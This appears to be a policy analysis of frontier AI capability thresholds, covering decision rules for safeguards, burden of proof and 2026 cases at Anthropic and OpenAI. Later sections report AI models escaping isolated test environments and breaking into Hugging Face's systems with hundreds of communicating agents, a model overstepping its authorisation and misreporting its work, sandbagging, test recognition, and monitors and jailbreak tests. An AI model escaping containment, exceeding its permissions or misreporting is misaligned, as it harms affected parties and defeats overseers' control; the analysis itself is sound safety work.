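Suppose the developer in the 50-task example considered every success rate equally likely before the test. After 20 successes, there is about an 8% chance that the model's true rate is above 50%. This is higher than the 5% cutoff, so the developer should apply the safeguards. After 19 successes, the chance is 4.6%, and the developer could go without them, although the Wilson interval would still include 50%. The two rules give similar answers only because *L* is 20 times *C*. If *L* were 100 times *C*, the cutoff would be 1%, and the model would have to score much lower for the developer to go without safeguards.

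These probabilities account only for sampling error. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its testers missed enough of the model's ability to put it over the threshold, the developer should apply the safeguards even if the model solved only 15 tasks.

A developer that follows this rule will often apply safeguards to harmless models. If it applies them to twenty models that each have a 5% chance of being above the threshold, on average nineteen won't need them. The safeguards cost $200 million in total, which equals the harm they avert for the one model that needs them. At any probability above 5%, they avert more harm on average than they cost, although people may later call them excessive.

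Withholding a model usually costs more than applying safeguards, because nobody outside the company gets its benefits. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and withholding costs $40 million. Suppose also that a model above the threshold would cause $250 million of expected harm without safeguards, and that safeguards would avert $200 million of that harm, while withholding would avert all of it. Withholding the model instead of applying safeguards then costs an extra $30 million and averts an extra $50 million of harm if the model is above the threshold. The developer should therefore withhold the model only if the probability that it is above the threshold exceeds 60% (30/50). If the probability is between 5% (10/200) and 60%, the developer should release the model with safeguards.

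If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must either withhold the model or release it without them. It should withhold the model if the probability exceeds 16% (40/250). So a developer that prepares safeguards early will less often have a good reason to withhold a model.

Cheaper safeguards also make the decision easier. If they cost $2 million instead of $10 million, the cutoff for applying them falls from 5% to 1%, and developers have less reason to argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

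### When nobody knows the harm

A developer can roughly estimate what its safeguards cost, but it has no reliable figure for *L*, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. If the safeguards cost $10 million, an analyst who estimated *L* at $20 million would apply them only if the model had at least a 50% chance of being above the threshold. An analyst who estimated *L* at $2 billion would apply them at 0.5%. The two would disagree about a model with an 8% chance, and further tests of the model might never settle their disagreement.

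For the largest harms, the rule can stop distinguishing between models. If *L* is $100 billion, the cutoff is 0.01%, and no developer can be that confident in its threat model and elicitation. A developer would therefore have to apply the safeguards to every model with a plausible route to the harm.

The rule also uses one value of *L* for the harm from every model above the threshold, even though a model just above it may be hardly more dangerous than one just below. If the evidence suggests that a model could be slightly over the threshold but not far above it, the developer should use a lower *L* and accept a higher probability that the model is over.

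Even without an agreed value for *L*, people can use the rule to examine a decision. Suppose a company thinks a model has an 8% chance of being above the threshold and releases it without $10 million of safeguards. The company is acting as though the safeguards would avert less than $125 million of expected harm if the model is above the threshold (10/0.08). Outsiders can ask whether that is believable for a threshold that concerns, say, weapons capable of killing thousands of people. They can also ask whose costs the company counted, since it pays for much of the safeguards but the public would suffer most of the harm.

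### Who has to prove what

With 50 tasks, a developer can rule out a true success rate of 50% if the model solves 18 or fewer, and can conclude that the true rate is higher if it solves 32 or more. A result from 19 to 31 supports neither conclusion, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the company. To treat a model as below a threshold, its staff had to write a report arguing that the threshold was sufficiently far away, and to make a compelling case that no untested threat posed a substantial risk. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend an "affirmative safety" approach and advise erring on the side of safety when data are limited.

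The burden of proof should fall on the developer, because it has the model, the test records and the staff to run more tests, so it can usually resolve doubts more easily than anyone else. If critics had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer would gain by testing less, since weak tests seldom produce such proof.

The main objection is that a developer can never show conclusively that it has thought of every threat or tried every way to bring out an ability. If sceptics can always raise another possibility, the developer will have to treat every capable model as dangerous. The burden of proof therefore needs a standard of proof that a harmless model could realistically meet, such as a probability below 5%.

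The standard of evidence should also depend on the decision. Police need strong evidence to punish someone with a ticket. Adding a filter to a product imposes much less on people, so a company can reasonably do it on weak evidence. A government would need stronger evidence to ban the product, for the same reason that withholding a model has a higher cutoff than applying safeguards.

A developer also has to decide what to do when a model may be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the options of finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or using a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had not underperformed. The second option puts the burden on the developer, but it is only as reliable as the estimate of the upper bound.

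When companies announce that a model may have reached a threshold, their wording sometimes reflects different amounts of evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. A company may be unable to rule out that a model meets a threshold simply because its tests are poor, whereas preliminary evidence suggests that the tests found something. Under a policy that puts the burden of proof on the developer, either is enough to require action.

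### Early warnings

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs notice before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run its early warning evaluations often enough to get that notice. The next version of its framework gave these tests an "alert threshold". Under the current framework, an alert is meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment.

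The alert level must be far enough below the danger level to allow for progress between tests. Suppose new models gain 4 percentage points a month on a test and become dangerous at 50%. A company that tests every three months needs an alert at 38% or lower, since a model just below the alert could gain 12 points before the next test. If the company also needs two months to prepare safeguards, the alert should be at 30% or lower. Both figures should be lower still to allow for errors in the test.

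When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and makes a response plan. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the old threshold was too cautious, because staff will stop paying attention to a warning that every model sets off. But a company could also raise the threshold whenever a model reached it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether this was justified unless the company published its reasons.

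An alert can also prompt the company to run a more precise test. Under Google DeepMind's first framework, if a model reached the alert level before the safeguards were ready, the company could pause development or deployment, or take additional measures such as more precise early-warning tests. Such a test is worth paying for if the result could change the decision. In the earlier example, a developer with an 8% estimate and a 5% cutoff might avoid spending $10 million on safeguards if further testing brought the estimate below the cutoff. That would be much less likely if the estimate were 40%.

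### How often to test again

Early policies expressed some buffers and testing intervals in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned a sixfold buffer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that the company needed warning because it had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

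A developer can plan such a buffer because it knows roughly how much computing power its next model will use. If it tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and its tests give warning a sixfold increase before the danger level, effective compute can grow by another 50% (6/4 = 1.5) while staff run the tests and prepare a response.

Anthropic couldn't establish the sixfold buffer. It admitted in October 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to do so, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions later. If an ability appeared suddenly, a model could become dangerous within a buffer that had looked wide enough.

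The same policy required new tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, and staff used the extra time to improve their elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This reduced the uncertainty caused by rushed testing but left more time for models to improve between tests.

Whether testing every six months is enough depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so it triples in six months, which a sixfold buffer would easily cover. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, or 81-fold in a year, and a model could exceed the buffer between tests. The company would have to test at least every five months to stay within the buffer, and more often to have time to respond.

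The 2025 policy let Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer order a full assessment at any time. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger protections were ready. This shortened the interval before the next test for the models closest to a threshold.

### The cost of too much caution

A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will also block some from students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Staff who build protections for a harmless model have less time for other work, including protections for the next model. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic argued that safeguards should be proportional to risk so that the company could concentrate its strictest measures on the most dangerous models.

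A developer can reduce these burdens without ignoring the risk. Anthropic's policy allowed trusted users to have a version with fewer safeguards if vetting, monitoring and other controls gave equivalent assurance. When several temporary measures were safe enough, the company promised to choose the one that changed customers' experience least. Both provisions lower *C*, so a developer can justify acting at a lower probability of danger.

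Anthropic also argues in its current policy that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. The argument applies mainly to pausing or withholding a model. It is a much weaker reason not to add a filter, because a company can do that without giving up its place in the market.

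### What current policies specify

The latest policies from Anthropic and Google give more detail on when to reassess a model than on how much uncertainty to accept. The table compares them with OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| Policy | When the company assesses models | What calls for a response | What the policy leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model | A model that reaches a threshold calls for a "strong argument" that it is safe | What counts as "significantly more capable" and as a strong argument |
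| Google, April 2026 | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version improves enough to undermine the case for accepting the risk | A model that reaches an alert threshold | Where to set the alert, how close a model is to a critical level, and what risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | During development and before deployment, using quick tests and occasional deeper studies | A model that reaches the High or Critical level | How much help is "meaningful" and when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

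Anthropic no longer uses a fourfold increase in effective compute to decide when to reassess a model. This avoids relying on a measure that the company had described as an open research question, but outsiders can't predict reassessments as easily. Its policy acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

Under its framework, Google may test a later version of a model lightly, with automated benchmarks, to confirm that it is still below a critical level. Google may also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers. The framework states that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

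AI Lab Watch found it very unclear what level of assurance OpenAI would accept for its safeguards against misuse. A developer needs to set that level for its safeguards as well as its capability tests, because a red team's failure to break a filter leaves the same kinds of doubt as a model's failure at a task.

Developers rely more on judgement as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

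A developer could make these judgements easier to check, although more detailed testing rules wouldn't remove the need for them. Before testing a model, it could publish how probable a threshold crossing would have to be for it to add safeguards, and the higher probability that would lead it to withhold the model. After testing, it could publish its estimate of that probability, with separate allowances for sampling error, doubtful tests, abilities the tests missed and later improvement. Outsiders could then challenge a particular number, such as an allowance of 8 percentage points for better elicitation, even if the company kept the test questions secret.

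## What have developers done when models approached a threshold?

When the evidence has been unclear, Anthropic and OpenAI have usually applied stronger safeguards before they finished investigating. Both did this for biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI did it for cyberattacks in 2026. The threshold for automated AI research is different because it can depend on how fast a whole company is making progress. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold, although it did not think its newest model had met it.

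| Date | Model | Threshold | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | Applied stronger protections as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level for biology | Treated the model as High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | Treated the model as High |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Not crossed |
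| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research | Neither crossed |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
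| 10 November 2026 | No single model | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research | Met, because of expected progress |

### Biology: protections without an answer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it also could not show that the model was far enough below it for ordinary protections to suffice. This was a precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a model as above a threshold because it can't rule that out.

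To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. While Anthropic was still upgrading the protections, it could do the required check of whether the model needed even stronger ones.

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level for biology and described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and consulting outside experts. The next month it designated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High. This too was a precaution, as OpenAI did not claim to have definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

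Neither company had to determine whether its model had crossed the threshold before releasing it. Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to implement its precautionary ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

In February 2026 Anthropic was still in what it called a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that a given model posed little risk, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended, as happened with Hong and colleagues' trial.

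This delay matters more when a study finds that an old model gave novices no help, because a developer can't assume the same of its more capable successors. A company that wanted to remove its safeguards would need a new trial for each much stronger model, and would have to finish it before the next such model arrived. If the study instead finds that the old model gave substantial help, its successors probably do too, so a developer can use the result to justify safeguards for all of them.

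The ambiguity also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had expected to do so with evidence that a model had reached a threshold, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Rivals that don't share a company's doubts have little reason to copy the precautions it takes because of them. Even so, Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons.

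### Novel weapons: help without replacing a specialist

Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026, the company published a system card for Claude Mythos 5, describing the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic concluded that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold.

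These two judgements are compatible because a model reaches the threshold only if it can substitute for a leading specialist. Suppose a well-funded team has a 1% chance of making a novel weapon without a specialist and a 40% chance with one. A model that raises the team's chance from 1% to 5% makes success five times as likely, which is a significant uplift by most standards. But it adds only a small part of what the specialist would.

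A model found to be below this threshold can therefore still add substantial risk. If ten teams tried in the example above, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 while the model stayed below the threshold.

Anthropic's ordinary weapons safeguards cover part of this gap because they also apply to models below the higher threshold. But Anthropic designed the ASL-3 deployment standard mainly to guard against people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". A team with millions of dollars could spend much longer looking for ways around a filter, or combine harmless-looking answers from several accounts. So if a model gives well-resourced groups significant help, Anthropic needs evidence that its safeguards work against those groups, whether or not the model can replace a specialist.

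Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the novel-weapons threshold for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Later events are unlikely to show whether it was right about either model. A proper trial is impractical, and a year without an attack would be weak evidence because such attacks are rare and the public versions of the models have safeguards.

A developer can also reduce this risk by choosing its users. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations that it has vetted through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Vetting lets legitimate laboratories use abilities that would be dangerous in other hands, but the safety case then also depends on the vetting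 working and on approved users keeping their accounts secure.

### Cyberattacks: from doubt to demonstration

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. By August it had assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical, though that doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level.

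On the night of August 6, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical-level abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

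OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to deploy the model. OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

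The threshold was only one reason for these measures. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, along with training of other models, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI was already monitoring training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Because of the 7 August finding, it extended this monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools.

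OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise are expected to pause the activity. Precaution at the Critical level is therefore much more burdensome than adding a filter to a finished product, so a developer has more to gain from finding out whether the model has crossed the threshold.

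OpenAI did find out, or at least became confident, within 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical and described the evidence, including a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

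On the new test, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than Sol did, while writing much less text. It also found two undisclosed flaws (zero-days) and used them in an attack.

OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that had both been hardened, or given extra protection against attack. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to keep web pages away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

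These attacks are much better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, because a working attack shows the ability directly and Astra could not have copied an attack on a flaw that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's examples don't quite establish everything in its definition of the Critical level, however. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI described attacks on a few systems, and human experts led some of the assessments. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI had to generalise from its examples to reach that conclusion, which is reasonable when the conclusion leads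 to more caution.

OpenAI could settle the cybersecurity question faster than Anthropic could settle the biological one because it could test something close to the real danger. A model can attack a real browser on a researcher's own computer, and the researcher can report the flaws to the browser's makers to fix. Nobody can safely ask novices to make a real pathogen. Cyber tests also take days, while biological tests take months, and it is usually clear whether an attack on a test machine worked.

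### Releasing a Critical model

Once OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities. OpenAI needed safeguards against people using the model to attack others and against the model carrying out attacks without anyone's permission.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In one set of tests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation illustrates why the safety case also needs the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI uses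 to catch some of what the model fails to refuse.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, giving them first to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published test results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not for the ordinary version. Testing the model with that access is appropriate for judging its capability.

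OpenAI tested whether Astra would carry out unauthorised attacks, using a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. It set extremely difficult tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would break into those instead of solving the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but less so if Astra recognised the simulation as a test. Good results for one model also may not carry over to the next. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, over alignment problems.

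OpenAI added monitors that check the released model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It expected the monitors to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In the chat product, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

OpenAI concluded that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it gave less support for this conclusion than for the Critical designation. It was still doing a new round of red-teaming and promised more details in the system card. It also didn't estimate how likely a serious attack would be with the measures in place. A browser maker can check whether a reported flaw is real, but outsiders have no comparably simple way to confirm that the safeguards are good enough.

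### Automated AI research: has progress doubled?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers both replacing its research staff and doubling the rate of progress. In 2026 the dispute was almost entirely about the doubling.

Anthropic at first gave weak evidence for its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that part of the company's February risk report and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the report. It recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answer options, and measures that would detect progress earlier.

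METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. This evidence supports the conclusion, but it can't justify the decision to release the model, since a company making that decision can't yet know whether problems will appear after release.

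In Anthropic's August risk report, leading indicators suggested that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR had access to both the public report and a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then.

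METR could hold both views because this threshold is an early warning, not a measure of danger. Models could double a company's rate of progress while posing little immediate risk, but the company would still need to prepare for the models that faster progress will produce.

METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it again found no sustained doubling.

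On 5 November METR published a broader study of Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined internal test results, staffing and computing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR's estimate depends mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. The table shows that the result depends on the choice of method and models. The 1.9 figure comes from *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express, and the two results below it come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The September estimate comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating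 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where thezvi attributed it to the Opus 5.5 system card.

| Estimate | Rate of progress, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August figures | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| METR: Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR: range across methods of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
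| METR: with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

The unreleased models affected the assessment of Anthropic's pace. According to thezvi, anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Outsiders therefore can't check a claim about Anthropic's current pace by testing its public models.

Anthropic's definition also requires the rate to be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, so a confirmed doubling would not be enough by itself. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and the rate without AI would be 1.18 times the old one. The current rate is about 1.6 times that (1.9/1.18), which is less than the required two. Applying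 the same 80% to METR's whole interval gives a range from about 1.4 to 2.1, so the evidence doesn't rule out that the threshold has been met.

This calculation is rough, because METR's 80% is a guess and other ways of dividing the credit would give different results. But it shows how someone could accept METR's main finding and still doubt that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, based on the study and the wording of the company's policy.

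Staff surveys did little to settle the question. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those reports were accurate, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity came with only a doubling of progress. Anthropic had warned that doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. People may overestimate their gains, or save time on work that contributes little to better models.

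METR more confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. It also found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within the next year, though its view changed during the study and it warned that it might have missed one. It did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

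The study was also limited because most of its tasks had clear right answers, and METR said the acceleration might not extend to less well-defined work. Anthropic meant the threshold to describe the real pace of research, but it ended up depending on benchmark scores, with the same doubts about what they measure.

METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages and regretted that the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

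Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what caused the speedup would damage Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable argument for withholding Anthropic's methods, but a weaker one for withholding a number that only shows how fast the company is moving. METR did note, however, that some redacted details were difficult to describe without revealing others.

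### What Anthropic declared in November

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Five days later, the company declared that it had met the threshold. The Financial Times reported in mid-November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

The declaration appeared in a filing for Anthropic's planned public share sale. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It explicitly did not base the determination on what it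 had observed from current models.

Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos 5.2 the day before. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing its research staff. That judgment about a single model is consistent with the later statement, which concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

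Anthropic's policy allows this kind of determination, because the doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it. The rule makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after a company has built the models that score better. At double the usual rate, a company makes a normal year's progress in six months, so if the evidence came six months late, its safeguards would be a year's worth of normal progress behind.

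Outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR could not describe the forecasts it had seen for future models, because Anthropic had redacted them. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to warn investors early, so the declaration may partly reflect caution about disclosure. The public evidence supports a finding that Anthropic was close to the threshold, but doesn't independently show that the company had met it.

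The immediate effect was also limited. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It plans more ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It also wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

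Several of these plans, including the central records and the improved red-teaming, were already among the goals Anthropic listed in February, which it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt stricter measures at this threshold, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its determination therefore did not automatically stop any training or release, whereas OpenAI's Critical level required safeguards during Astra's development.

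Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed training its next model. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He described it as a step to meet a higher standard of safety. Anthropic told investors that it was still working out the implications.

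## What do capability thresholds miss, and would estimating risk directly do better?

A capability threshold marks the point at which a model is able to help cause a harm. Whether the harm occurs also depends on how the model tends to behave, what happens before its release, and how well the safeguards work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had problems in these areas, which they could not have prevented by knowing whether a model had crossed a threshold. A direct estimate of risk can account for all of these factors, but nobody can yet make one precise enough to decide a release by itself.

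### A model that overstepped its instructions

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

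Both of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6 Astra's successor concern behaviour and are unrelated to any threshold. The company had designated Astra itself as Critical, its highest threshold in cybersecurity, but had begun to release it earlier that month because it judged the safeguards good enough.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose an agent has to repair a program but lacks permission to open a database it needs. A lazy agent stops, while an agent that oversteps finds an employee's password and uses it. The user wants an agent that looks for a permitted route and asks if there isn't one. All three agents may be equally able to find the password, so a test of that ability would not distinguish them.

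OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave such problems a lower status. It listed "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance) and "undermining safeguards" as research categories, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. Only the tracked categories of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement had mature evaluations and continuing safeguards. One condition for tracking a capability was that OpenAI could measure it, which is sensible for a threshold but leaves out real dangers that are hard to measure.

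A developer could also set a limit on bad behaviour, but would need a different kind of evidence. One success can show that a model is able to do something. To measure a tendency, the developer has to estimate how often the model misbehaves, and even a very low rate matters when a model does millions of tasks. If a model never oversteps in 1,000 test tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3% (3/1,000). At a million tasks a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 violations a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a violation.

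The tests would also have to resemble real work closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If they do, three million clean tests could still be weak evidence of how a model will behave after release. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, in its September guidelines on training, advises developers to set "blocking thresholds" for how often models recognise tests. Such a threshold would help a developer judge how far to trust its other results.

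### An attack during a test

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, CBS News reports. The models were trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation and were looking for information about it. METR investigated and counted about 1,200 agents, or running copies, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

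At least one of the models was unreleased, so a rule about release could not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's framework did cover development, but only for Critical models. It could therefore require strong protections for a High model after release but none during testing.

Capability evaluations can increase this danger because testers have to bring out a model's full ability before they know how capable it is. The containment for a test therefore has to withstand the most capable model the testers might plausibly have, and better elicitation makes the model harder to contain.

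The omission comes from where a company puts the checkpoint, not from using capability as a measure. Before starting the full set of tests, a company could require strong containment for any model that might be High. It would have to predict the model's capability from earlier models and from quick tests that give the model little freedom.

### A way around the safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic said the two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger protections against cyber misuse. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

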